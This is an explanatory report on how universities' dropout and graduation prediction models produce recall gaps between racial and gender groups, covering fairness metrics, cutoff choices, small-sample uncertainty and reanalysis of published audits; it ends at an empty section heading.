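# Recall Gaps Between Student Groups in University Dropout and Graduation Prediction

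## How universities predict student success, and what recall means there

Universities use statistical models to estimate how likely each student is to graduate or return for another term. The models are trained on the records of earlier students, whose outcomes are known, and then applied to students whose outcomes are not yet known. This practice, called predictive analytics, is common in the United States. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 colleges and universities, published in 2018, in which 89% reported some investment in it. Universities use these models because many students don't graduate on time and there are too few advisers to reach every student who needs help in time. As of 2018, fewer than two-thirds of American college students graduated within six years (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021, *Should College Dropout Prediction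 Models Include Protected Attributes?*).

Every such model wrongly predicts that some students will graduate and that others will leave. Researchers have found that these errors are more common in some groups than in others. They measure this difference with recall, the share of students with a given outcome for whom the model predicted that outcome. A recall gap is the difference in recall between two groups, in percentage points.

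### From a student's record to an adviser's list

An early warning system is software that scores enrolled students and flags those at risk, so that advisers can contact them. Universities already hold much of the data these systems use when a student enters. Yu and colleagues built a dropout model with 58 inputs for one of the largest public universities in the United States. The inputs included gender, race or ethnicity, age, financial need, high school grades, SAT or ACT scores, major, whether the student was the first in their family to attend college, and whether they studied part-time. At the end of the first term, the researchers could add the student's grade average, the spread of their letter grades, and the level of the courses they took.

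Other developers use fewer inputs or many more. Gándara and colleagues used 27. EAB, one of the main software vendors, trains its model on ten years of a university's records and more than 40 inputs, according to its 2018 guide *Understanding the Risk Score*. One raw item, such as grades, can yield several inputs, because a student with all Bs is more likely to succeed than one with the same 3.0 average from an even mix of As and Cs. According to the *Prediction Model Overview* from Civitas Learning, another vendor, its model typically considers over 100 variables, including activity on course websites, and some client universities add swipes of the campus identity card.

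Universities and researchers choose different outcomes for these models to predict. Gándara and colleagues counted a student as successful if she held a bachelor's degree eight years after she was due to finish high school. EAB offers universities several options, including graduation within four years, graduation within six, and return the next term or the next fall. Yu and colleagues defined dropout as not being enrolled one year after entry, partly because their records covered too few years to show who graduated. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of the public college in Ontario that it studied, where students succeed if they complete the program within the allowed period. A student who transfers to another institution therefore counts as a failure, as does one who fails her courses.

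The choice of outcome also determines the base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome. Only about 4% of first-year students at the University of Oregon fail to return for their second term. At the university that Yu and colleagues studied, 16.9% of students on campus and 40.7% of those in fully online programs had left after a year. Rare outcomes are much harder to predict, so recall figures for different outcomes are not directly comparable.

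During training, the algorithm searches past records for combinations of inputs that went with graduating or leaving. Civitas Learning uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and averages their answers. For the imaginary student, the result is a single score, such as a 35% chance of dropping out. Developers check these scores on students whose records were not used in training. Yu and colleagues trained on earlier cohorts, then compared predictions with outcomes for everyone who entered in fall 2018. Civitas Learning requires predicted and actual rates to agree within 5% for the student population as a whole. A model can meet that requirement even if its scores are too low for one group and too high for another.

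A 35% risk is still not a yes or a no. The university needs a cutoff, the predicted probability at which a score becomes a prediction, and there are several ways to choose one:

- With the common default of 50%, the student gets no flag.
- Yu and colleagues set the cutoff so that the share of new students flagged matched the share of past students who had dropped out. On campus that means roughly the riskiest 17%, and she may well be among them.
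- At the University of Oregon, as Greenstein, Crider-Phillips and colleagues (2023) recount in *Predicting Risk Earlier*, the analysts settled with advising staff how many students the list should hold at most. The model selected 450 from the 2021 entering class.
- The cutoffs that McConvey and colleagues used flag between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which is about what advisers can handle.

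Vendors often show advisers bands instead of a single cutoff. DU's *Predictive Insights and Student Engagement*, a help page for staff at the University of Denver, puts a student with a 50% chance of staying enrolled in the "moderate" band, one with 70% in "high" and one with 90% in "very high". Recall can't be calculated until someone decides which bands count as a flag.

UTA's *Civitas IFA Website*, from the University of Texas at Arlington, explains how advisers can list students with low or very low scores, then email them all at once or export their names to a spreadsheet. EAB's slides *Using Navigate Analytics to Inform Data-Driven Planning* (2022) add that a university can redistribute advisers' caseloads by predicted need. The slides illustrate what EAB thinks its product offers with the example of two biology majors who each have a 2.5 average and 30 credits. One eventually graduates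 and the other leaves, but an adviser who looks only at grades cannot tell them apart.

### Who builds the systems and what the predictions decide

Some universities build their own prediction models. Greenstein and colleagues at Oregon did so after staff lost confidence in a vendor's product the university had bought, which gave little view of which variables it used or how well it worked for vulnerable students. Georgia State University is the best-known user of alerts. Its system went live in August 2012 and, according to Georgia State's *Advisement GPS* (2014), used more than two million past grades to produce over 700 kinds of alert and a forecast of how each student would do in every major. According to Dutta's *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), it now checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors.

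Many other universities buy their models. *Selling Student Success* (Vasquez, Gándara and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that by 2019 about a third of American four-year institutions had contracted with a for-profit vendor, in a market of more than 30 companies. EAB's product, Navigate, had over 500 client schools in 2021. A university that buys a model usually cannot inspect or change it, and sometimes does not know what its inputs are. The news site The Markup found that administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, did not know that race was one of them (*Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*, 2021).

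Vendors most often advertise these predictions for advising, but universities can also use them in admissions, course recommendations and budgeting. Insight Into Academia's *From Early Alerts to Enrollment Strategy* lists tools that let a university test simulated financial aid offers against its tuition revenue targets. Vasquez and colleagues read 132 public documents from 15 vendors and found that the companies also market advising software largely as a solution to a financial problem, since universities lose tuition when students leave.

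### Graduate recall and dropout recall

Suppose 1,000 students enter a university and 700 graduate. A model predicts that 750 will graduate and flags the other 250 as at risk. Of the 750 predicted to graduate, 630 do. These figures are enough to fill in a confusion matrix, a table that compares predictions with outcomes.

| | Predicted to graduate | Flagged as at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated | 630 | 70 | 700 |
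| Left | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

Graduate recall is the share of actual graduates whom the model predicted would graduate, here 630 out of 700, or 90%. Dropout recall is the share of actual dropouts whom the model flagged, here 180 out of 300, or 60%. The false negative rate is one minus recall, so it is 10% if graduation is the outcome of interest and 40% if dropout is. Of the 250 flagged students, 70 (28%) would have graduated anyway.

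The model is right about 810 students in all, an accuracy of 81%. A model that predicted graduation for everybody would reach 70%, with a dropout recall of zero. In a real example, Yu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 83.9% for on-campus students, where predicting that everyone would return would have scored 83.1%. Their dropout recall was 67.3% for online students and 54.1% for on-campus students, so the model missed nearly half of the on-campus students who dropped out.

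Moving the cutoff to flag more students raises recall for those who will leave and lowers it for those who will graduate, so a recall figure means little without the number of students flagged. Greenstein and colleagues report both. Oregon's 450 flagged students included 64 who did not return, which was 35% of all non-returners, while a random selection of the same size would have found 10%. About six in seven of the flagged students did return. Civitas Learning states that its score on the first day of term has identified 82% of the students who later failed to persist. This dropout recall is much higher, but the company gives it without the number of students flagged, and any model can reach 82% by flagging enough people.

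### One error, two names

Statisticians call the outcome a model is meant to detect "positive", whether or not it is desirable. Studies of student success differ on which outcome that is. Gándara and colleagues count graduation as positive, and McConvey and colleagues count program completion, while Yu and colleagues count dropout. Changing the positive outcome changes the names of the four cells in the example.

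| Students in the example | If graduation is positive | If dropout is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 630 graduates, predicted to graduate | true positives | true negatives |
| 70 graduates, flagged | false negatives | false positives |
| 120 leavers, not flagged | false positives | false negatives |
| 180 leavers, flagged | true negatives | true positives |

Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 10% of the white students who graduate and 20% of the Black students who graduate will drop out. A researcher who treats graduation as the positive outcome will report a higher false negative rate for Black students and a recall gap of ten percentage points. A researcher who treats dropout as the positive outcome will report the same errors as a higher false positive rate for Black students. If the model identifies the same share of dropouts in both groups, the second researcher will report no recall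 gap.

*Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), the American Educational Research Association's press release for the study by Gándara and colleagues, gives "false negative rates" of 33% for Black students and 28% for Hispanic students. Those figures are the shares of students without a degree who the model predicted would earn one, so under the study's own convention they are false positive rates. McConvey and colleagues deliberately switch conventions. They treat success as positive except when they compute the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen student who succeeds scores higher than a randomly chosen one who does not. For the AUC, they make the at-risk student the positive case, explaining that the system is meant to find such students.

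### What each error costs

The 120 leavers whom the model did not flag do not appear on any adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case, based on earlier fieldwork, of such a student. He is an international student who struggles with coursework in his third language, at a college where past international students mostly finished. The model scores him as likely to succeed, and his adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. How much the missed flag harmed him depends on whether a meeting would have helped, and the evidence on that is mixed. Vasquez and colleagues describe an evaluation of advising prompted by predictions at 11 large public universities. It found no significant improvement in credits earned or in retention across the whole sample, and Georgia State was the one exception.

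For the 70 flagged students who would have graduated anyway, the harm depends on what the university does with the flag. An unneeded meeting does a student little harm, though it takes a slot that someone else could have used, and she may see it as a sign that she does not belong. Steering her toward another major is worse. Navigate showed advisers whether a student's risk in her chosen major was high, moderate or low, and its Major Explorer function showed how that risk might fall if she switched. The Markup obtained data from four universities where the software rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of white students. Those rates do not measure how many of the flagged students would have graduated, but steering is still a concern because an adviser cannot tell which flags are mistaken. Texas A&M responded by removing the scores from advisers' dashboards and asking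 EAB for models without race. Dutta adds that a low score can be self-fulfilling if it leads a university to give the student less support.

In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) write that a model that underestimates Black and Hispanic students' chances of success could keep them out if it guides admissions, push them toward easier courses if it guides recommendations, and send them extra help if it guides support. However, in *Are algorithms biased in education?*, Bird, Castleman and Song (2025) examined models of course and degree completion at community colleges and concluded that bias would lead to fewer Black students near the cutoff receiving support. Graduate recall therefore matters more when a flag can deny a student an opportunity, while dropout recall matters more when a flag brings help.

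### Three groups of students and three candidate explanations

Women tend to drop out less often than men. Among the new campus students on whom Yu and colleagues tested their model, 14.0% of women and 15.6% of men dropped out. Underrepresented minority (URM) students in the same group dropped out more often than other students, at 16.8% compared with 13.7%. Yu and colleagues count any student who is neither white nor Asian as URM, but definitions vary, and Gándara and colleagues report Black, Hispanic and multiracial students separately.

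Some student records lack inputs that the model uses, such as test scores or earlier grades. Yu and colleagues kept these students and added a marker for some of the missing values, including test scores. In their main results, Gándara and colleagues dropped every student with any missing value (complete-case deletion). In a separate run, they used imputation, which fills each blank with an estimate made from other data. Dropped students get no prediction, so recall figures don't include them. Missing data can also prevent comparisons between groups. The Ontario college knew whether a student was the first in the family to attend college for only 47% of its records, so McConvey and colleagues could not compare error rates between these students and others.

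Researchers have three candidate explanations for the recall gaps between such groups:

- **Different graduation rates and a single cutoff.** If a smaller share of one group graduates and everyone faces the same cutoff, the model will tend to flag more of that group's eventual graduates, even when its scores are calibrated, meaning that students given the same score have the same actual success rate whatever their group.
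- **Less informative records.** The data that universities hold may predict some groups' outcomes less well, as Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, concluded for Black community college students, above all new ones.
- **Missing data.** Blanks may be more common in some groups' records, and dropping those students or filling in estimates may make the predictions worse for them.

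## How recall gaps are measured, and how certain they are

Researchers measure recall gaps in several ways, which can give different results for the same predictions. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 students, of whom 700 graduate and 300 leave. A model separates graduates from leavers equally well in both groups, scoring graduates one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) higher on average. But it scores everyone in group B half a standard deviation too low, and the university applies the same cutoff to both groups.

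| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates predicted to graduate | 589 | 484 |
| Graduates flagged | 111 | 216 |
| Leavers not flagged | 150 | 93 |
| Leavers flagged | 150 | 207 |
| Graduate recall | 84% | 69% |
| Dropout recall | 50% | 69% |

Graduate recall is 15 points lower in group B, and dropout recall is 19 points higher. Both gaps come from the same fault in the scores.

### What each measure shows

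In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a student graduated, Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicted the student would graduate, and S is the student's score. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the share of group A's graduates whom the model predicted would graduate.

- **Equal opportunity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B). Both groups have the same graduate recall. The example misses this by 15 points.
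- **Predictive equality:** P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B). The model fails to flag the same share of leavers in both groups, which means that dropout recall is equal. The example misses this by 19 points.
- **Equalized odds:** both equations above hold at once.
- **Statistical parity:** P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The model predicts graduation for the same share of each group, whatever happens later. In the example the shares are 74% and 58%.
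- **Calibration by group:** P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. In the example, 59% of group A's students who score exactly at the cutoff graduate, against 70% of group B's.
- **ABROCA** (absolute between-ROC area): ∫₀¹ |f(x) − g(x)| dx, where f(x) and g(x) are the two groups' graduate recall when the model misses a share x of each group's leavers. In the example it is zero.

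Only equal opportunity and predictive equality measure recall gaps directly, and each measures the other's gap if a researcher counts dropout as the positive outcome. Equalized odds covers both gaps, but analysts often reduce it to the larger one, as Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) do in *One Model Many Scores*. In the example, the larger gap is 19 points, but a reader given only that figure could not tell that it refers to students who dropped out or that group B has the higher dropout recall.

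Statistical parity ignores outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a biased model from one that correctly predicts different graduation rates. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) object to it for this reason in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. A model that satisfies statistical parity must flag women and men at the same rate even if women leave a course more often, so fewer of the women who need help will get it.

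In the example, checking calibration by group shows that the recall gap arises because group B's students graduate more often than their scores imply. But a calibrated model can still have a recall gap. When groups graduate at different rates, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. Bird and colleagues encountered this conflict in Virginia's community colleges.

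ABROCA measures the area between two groups' ROC curves. Each curve plots graduate recall against the share of leavers missed at every possible cutoff, and the area under it is the AUC. Gardner and colleagues proposed ABROCA because two curves can cross, and one group's advantage at some cutoffs can then cancel the other's elsewhere when only the AUCs are compared. In a business course among the 44 online courses they studied, the curves for men and women crossed at four points and lay far apart over much of the remaining range.

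However, ABROCA compares the groups at points where the model misses the same share of each group's leavers, and those shares may never be equal at a university that uses a single cutoff. In the example, the model misses 50% of group A's leavers and 31% of group B's. The two groups are at different points on the same curve, so their graduate recall differs by 15 points even though ABROCA is zero. A large ABROCA also does not show which group is worse off, because the formula takes absolute values.

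A poor model can also have a low ABROCA. Of the five dropout models that Gardner and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest average ABROCA (0.018) had an average AUC of 0.558, little better than guessing. A classification tree had a higher ABROCA (0.028) but also a higher AUC (0.715). The tree would be far more useful to advisers, and its ABROCA is not a reason to reject it.

### Choices that change the reported gap

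The choice of cutoff alone can make a gap look small or large. In the table below, the invented students and their scores stay the same and only the cutoff changes.

| Share of all students flagged | Graduate recall, A and B | Gap | Dropout recall, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.7% and 93.3% | 4.4 | 15.9% and 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 34% | 84.1% and 69.1% | 15.0 | 50.0% and 69.1% | 19.1 |
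| 51% | 69.1% and 50.0% | 19.1 | 69.1% and 84.1% | 15.0 |

When few students leave, few have a predicted dropout risk above 50%, so the default cutoff flags hardly anyone. Graduate recall is then close to 100% in every group, which is enough to make the gap small. A cutoff that matches the historical dropout rate, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, flags more students and usually reveals a larger gap in graduate recall. In the example, where 30% of students leave, this cutoff would fall close to the middle row.

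The size of a recall gap also depends on the comparison group. Suppose a test set has 400 white graduates with a recall of 90%, 100 Asian graduates with 90%, 150 Hispanic graduates with 86% and 50 Black graduates with 70%. Comparing Black with white students, in line with Gardner and colleagues' baseline-group method, gives a gap of 20 points. Comparing Black students with everyone else gives 19 points. Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues (2024) use this one-versus-rest approach in *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success*. Merging Black and Hispanic students into one URM category gives a recall of 82%, against 90% for white and Asian students. That gap is 8 points, because the larger Hispanic group raises the URM average. Merging gives bigger samples, but a URM gap does not show the gap for any group inside it.

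Measuring recall by one attribute at a time can hide gaps completely. For example, if recall is 75% for Black women and white men and 95% for Black men and white women, with 100 graduates in each group, then it is 85% for women, men, Black students and white students. Comparing students by race alone or gender alone would show no gap, even though recall is 20 points lower for Black women than for Black men. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Reporting recall for combinations of attributes reveals such gaps, but each combination contains fewer students, so its recall is less certain.

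Finally, analysts choose which students to test on. Nezami and colleagues trained on a random 80% of students and tested on the other 20%, so both sets came from the same years. But a university applies its model to future students, so Yu and colleagues tested on a later cohort. Gardner and colleagues tested on the most recent session of each course.

Random splits can make a model look more accurate than it would be on new groups of students. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared random splits with tests on whole groups left out of training. On a dataset of 3,630 university students in 17 programs who graduated or dropped out, the model accounted for 65% of the variation in outcomes under random splits and 53% when the test students came from an unseen program. On a dataset of 145 students in nine courses, the model performed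 weakly under random splits and far worse than predicting the average grade when tested on unseen groups. The study measured overall accuracy, not recall by race or gender, so it does not show whether recall gaps grow in such tests. It does show that a model can rely on patterns specific to one program, and those patterns may not hold for next year's students.

### How far analysts can move the result

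Since each choice has several defensible options, some researchers now run all the combinations, a method called multiverse analysis. Simson and colleagues did this for a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from US census data. In one of their two studies, they changed only the evaluation. They compared racial groups separately or as majority against minority, kept or excluded small groups, and scored the model on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in a single city. The 28 combinations gave vastly different fairness figures for the same predictions. A developer could therefore make a discriminating model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

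In *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025) built 6,912 versions of a model that predicts whether first-year students at a US public research university will return the next fall. About 98% of them do. The versions differed in 11 decisions, including whether to use race as an input and how to balance the training data.

One balancing method discards most of the returning students from the training data so that both outcomes are equally common. Most models trained this way had an equalized odds difference between racial groups that was 30 to 60 points smaller than in the other versions. The difference between men and women was larger. AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.25, and Tang and colleagues concluded that the racial gap was probably small because the model predicted badly for everyone. Leaving race out left AUC unchanged and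 reduced the racial difference by about 10 points in some versions.

When only 2% of students leave, a small racial group may have only a few leavers in the test set, so some of the differences between versions could be due to chance.

### What a handful of graduates can show

A recall figure is an estimate from the students who happened to be in the test set. The usual way to express its uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in about 95% of samples. For recall r among n graduates, the Wilson interval works well even when n is small. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

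(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Nezami and colleagues dropped every student with a missing value, which left only 13 Black graduates in one of their test sets. When they filled in the missing values instead, the test set had 62. The table uses these two counts and two others for comparison. The numbers of correct predictions in the table are assumptions.

| Graduates in the group | Predicted to graduate | Graduate recall | 95% interval |
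|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 50% to 92% |
| 25 | 20 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| 62 | 50 | 81% | 69% to 89% |
| 250 | 200 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Recall measured on 13 graduates is too uncertain to distinguish a model that misses half of a group's graduates from one that misses one in twelve. Each graduate changes recall by almost eight points, so smaller gaps cannot be detected. A group needs around 250 graduates in the test set to narrow the interval to about five points on either side. If the test set is a fifth of the data, the university needs records of about 1,250 graduates from that group.

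The gap between two groups is more uncertain still, because both recall figures can be wrong. Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals. If group 1 has recall r₁ with an interval from l₁ to u₁, and group 2 has r₂ with an interval from l₂ to u₂, the gap r₁ − r₂ runs from

(r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²) to (r₁ − r₂) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²).

The test set with 13 Black graduates also had 128 white graduates. If the model correctly identified 110 of the white graduates (86%) and 10 of the Black graduates (77%), the recall gap would be 9 percentage points, with an interval from 7 points in favor of Black students to 37 points against them.

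In *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) tried the method on the same 3,630 university students that Ma and Zhang used. Their model identified 32.1% of the women who dropped out and 38.4% of the men, a recall gap of 6.3 points. Although the test set had more than 1,000 students, the interval for the gap ran from −2.8 to 15.3. Because that range includes both zero and a gap of 15 points, the result does not show that recall is equal for men and women. Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because analysts too easily read a non-significant result as proof of fairness.

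They also simulated models that made errors at the same rate in every group. With 10 students in the smaller group and 990 in the other, the difference in false positive rates ranged from −11.5 to +18.8 points across the middle 90% of runs, so an analyst who saw only one run could have reported bias in either direction. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) add in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that sample size can itself bias such metrics, which matters most when the groups differ greatly in size.

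### Why averaging over many splits does not solve this

Researchers often repeat a random split many times and average the results. This removes the chance variation from which students land in the test set, but not from which students are in the dataset at all.

Nezami and colleagues' smaller dataset contained 94 Black students. If they graduated at the same rate as those in the test set, about 64 earned a degree. Over 100 splits, each graduate appears in a test set about 20 times, which produces about 1,300 predictions, but all of them are about the same 64 people. If those 64 happen to have more unusual records than Black graduates in general, every split is affected. Averaging over the splits can at best reduce the uncertainty to that of a single test on 64 graduates, where the interval is still about 20 points wide.

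The spread across splits is not a confidence interval, because the splits test the same people repeatedly. Ma and Zhang, who also ran 100 splits, use the spread appropriately, to check whether a model's advantage over a trivial prediction depends on the split. Dividing the spread by the square root of 100 to get a margin of error would treat those repeated tests as new evidence.

Choi and colleagues recommend bootstrapping when a university cannot collect more data. The analyst draws students at random from the existing data, with some appearing more than once, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The method works for measures such as AUC that have no simple formula, but it can only reuse students already in the data. If a model correctly identifies all 13 graduates in a group, every redrawn sample also has a recall of 100%, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The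 Wilson interval for the same 13 graduates runs from 77% to 100%.

### ABROCA in small samples

Small samples inflate ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. Random error can raise or lower a difference in recall, but it almost always leaves some area between the curves, even when the true area is zero. Borchers and Baker (2024) measured this inflation in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. They simulated two equally large groups for which a model worked equally well, with an AUC of 0.8 for both, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The true ABROCA was zero, but the median was 0.08 in test sets of 100 students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as is common in dropout prediction. An analyst should therefore expect an ABROCA of 0.04 from a few hundred students even when the model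 has no bias.

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that ABROCA values do not follow any of the standard distributions he tried, so ordinary significance tests can mislead. He proposes a randomization test instead, which shuffles the group labels among the students many times and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger value than the real labels.

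The test avoids many false alarms, but it often misses real differences. With 1,000 test students split evenly between two groups, it detected a true AUC difference of 0.1 about 80% of the time. It often needed well over 2,000 students to detect a difference of 0.05, and when groups or outcomes were unbalanced, its detection rate stayed low even with 2,000. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed 2,000 students. He used simulated data without missing values, and differences are unlikely to be easier to detect in real student records. Many published ABROCA findings of no bias may therefore only reflect small samples.

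### When the group labels are missing

All these measures require knowing which group each student belongs to. Some students decline to state their race, and some universities never ask about family education. Recall for a group then covers only the students recorded as belonging to it.

Suppose 200 first-generation students graduate, but the university has recorded first-generation status for only 100 of them. The model correctly predicted that 80 of those 100 would graduate. The group's true recall could be anywhere from 40%, if the model missed all of the other 100, to 90%, if it missed none. This uncertainty comes from missing records rather than sample size, so a confidence interval doesn't cover it. The range narrows only if the analyst can show that students with and without recorded status are alike.

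Some researchers guess missing group labels. Gardner and colleagues used a software library to infer gender from first names and excluded learners whose gender it could not infer confidently. The gaps they report therefore leave out learners with gender-neutral names.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied a related problem using US census data. Each audit compared several methods for reducing bias and recommended one. When he hid between 20% and all of the race and sex labels from those methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When he kept every label but reran the audit with a different random seed and a different sample of rows, it changed in 53.8%. The recommendations were therefore unstable even without missing labels, which the first figure alone would not have shown.

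Tomar always calculated the final gaps from the complete labels. His results therefore concern the choice of method and do not show that a university can measure a gap accurately when half its labels are missing.

### What an audit must publish

The size of the gap alone is not enough, partly because a gap can close when a model gets worse for the better-off group. In Tomar's audits, a method that adjusts cutoffs to satisfy equalized odds lost 13.3 points of accuracy for the whole population, and the accuracy of the worst-off combination of race and sex fell by the same amount. A reader who saw only a smaller gap would have taken that for an improvement. To check a recall gap, readers need:

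- the outcome, the date by which students had to reach it, and which result counts as positive;
- the four counts of the confusion matrix for every group, from which anyone can calculate graduate recall, dropout recall, the share flagged and the intervals above;
- the same counts for separate racial and ethnic groups and for combinations with gender, even where the analyst also reports a merged category such as URM, with very small counts masked to protect privacy;
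- the cutoff, how the analyst chose it, and the counts at one or two other cutoffs;
- the average score and the actual graduation rate of each group within bands of scores, as a check on calibration;
- the entry years of the students in the training and test sets, and how many students the analyst removed for missing data;
- a 95% interval for the gap and, where the analyst averaged over several splits, the number of different students in each group;
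- the range of the gap across reruns with other random seeds and across other reasonable choices of method;
- the number of students with no recorded race or gender, with their own four counts.

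## Gaps found in models that predict graduation

Few audits of graduation models publish everything on that list. Two publish enough to calculate graduate recall for each racial group. One is a study of a national sample by Gándara and colleagues. The other is an earlier study of one large university, which also publishes enough to estimate graduate recall for women and men.

### A national sample from the early 2000s

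Gándara and colleagues used the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a federal survey that followed Americans who were in 10th grade that year. The dataset has 15,244 students, but the researchers dropped every incomplete record and kept only students who attended a four-year college. The outcome was whether a student earned a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. The results describe people who went to college in the mid-2000s.

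Gándara and Anahideh explain that the 27 inputs cover family background, test scores, first-year college grades, college credits earned and features of the high school, such as its region and the share of pupils who qualify for cheaper lunches. Anahideh told Sparks (2024), in *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color*, that admissions officers could use such models to estimate whether an applicant would graduate. But applicants have no college grades or credits yet, so an admissions model would have less information than this one had. The team's earlier model, built from the same survey, used even later information. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) lists among its variables employment and marital status at the survey's last interview, when the outcome was already settled.

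Gándara and colleagues trained four common model types: a decision tree, a random forest, a logistic regression (a formula that gives each input a weight) and a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates graduates from the rest). They repeated this on 30 random splits of the data, keeping the mix of racial groups and outcomes the same in each training and test set. Average accuracy was 77%, with no significant difference between the four types. They report no cutoff, so they probably used the default of 50%.

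The detailed results are for the random forest.

| | Earned a degree | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed | Graduate recall | Dropout recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 71.8% | 12% | 65% | 88% | 35% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 6% | 73% | 94% | 27% |
| Black | 55.9% | 19% | 33% | 81% | 67% |
| Hispanic | 63.3% | 21% | 28% | 79% | 72% |

Graduate recall was 7 points lower for Black students than for white students, and 9 points lower for Hispanic students. The gaps in dropout recall were about four times as large and in the opposite direction. Among students who never earned a degree, the model flagged about seven in ten Black and Hispanic students, about a third of white students and about a quarter of Asian students. All four types of model erred in the same directions. With the support vector machine and the logistic regression, the shortfall in predicted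 degrees was clearly larger for Black than for Hispanic students. That difference disappeared when the researchers merged the two groups with multiracial students.

The number of Black students in the data limits the precision of these figures. The article gives their graduation rate as 55.851%, and the smallest group that could produce this rate is 188 students, of whom 105 graduated. If the data included only 188 Black students, each test set contained about 21 Black graduates. Averaging over 30 splits would then make the 81% recall at best as certain as a single test on all 105 graduates, which would have a 95% interval from 72% to 87%. The 88% recall for white students lies just outside that interval. Gándara and colleagues also found that the gaps varied much more between splits for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

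### Similar accuracy, different errors

The published rates are enough to calculate each group's overall accuracy. If b is the share of a group that graduates, m the share of its graduates whom the model predicted would fail, and s the share of its non-graduates whom the model predicted would succeed, then

accuracy = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)(1 − s).

For Black students this is 0.559 × 0.81 + 0.441 × 0.67, or about 75%. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 students from each group.

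| Per 1,000 students | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86 | 184 | 270 | 73% |
| Asian | 44 | 199 | 242 | 76% |
| Black | 106 | 146 | 252 | 75% |
| Hispanic | 133 | 103 | 236 | 76% |

The model's error rate was highest for white students, although the four groups were only three points apart. The groups differed much more in the kind of error. In more than half of the errors about Hispanic students, the model predicted that a student would not graduate, but the student did. That share was about a third for white students and less than a fifth for Asian students.

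These numbers support only part of what Gándara and colleagues conclude. They write in the abstract that the models are "less accurate when predicting success for racially minoritized students". If that refers to students who did succeed, it is correct and describes the same gap in graduate recall. In the discussion they go further, writing that the models yield "less accurate results for Black and Hispanic students, systematically making more errors", and Gándara repeated this almost word for word in the AERA press release. However, the random forest did not make more errors about these students. The confusion comes partly from the article's definitions, which treat any difference in error rates between groups as a difference in accuracy. The lower rate of false predictions of success among Black and Hispanic students therefore counts as worse performance, even though it means fewer mistakes.

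The result depends slightly on which figures are used. Gándara and Anahideh's 2025 article gives somewhat different error rates based on the same survey. The model predicted that 20% of Black graduates would fail, and that 39% of Black, 32% of Hispanic, 61% of white and 68% of Asian non-graduates would succeed. With the same graduation rates, accuracy would be 72% for Black, 74% for white, 75% for Hispanic and 77% for Asian students, which puts Black students last by two points. For a group of 188 students, an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about six points either way, so neither set of figures is precise enough to rank the groups.

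Gándara and Anahideh also write that prediction algorithms can underestimate success for Black and Hispanic students, which is true of the individual graduates whom the model expected to fail but not of the groups as a whole. The random forest predicted a degree for 60% of Black students, and 56% earned one. For Hispanic students, the figures were 61% and 63%. The model overestimated graduation much more for white students (84% predicted, 72% actual) and Asian students (89% and 73%). A single cutoff tends to produce this pattern when graduation rates differ. A university that used these predictions to assign advisers would overlook most of the white and Asian students who needed help.

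### Six-year graduation at one large university

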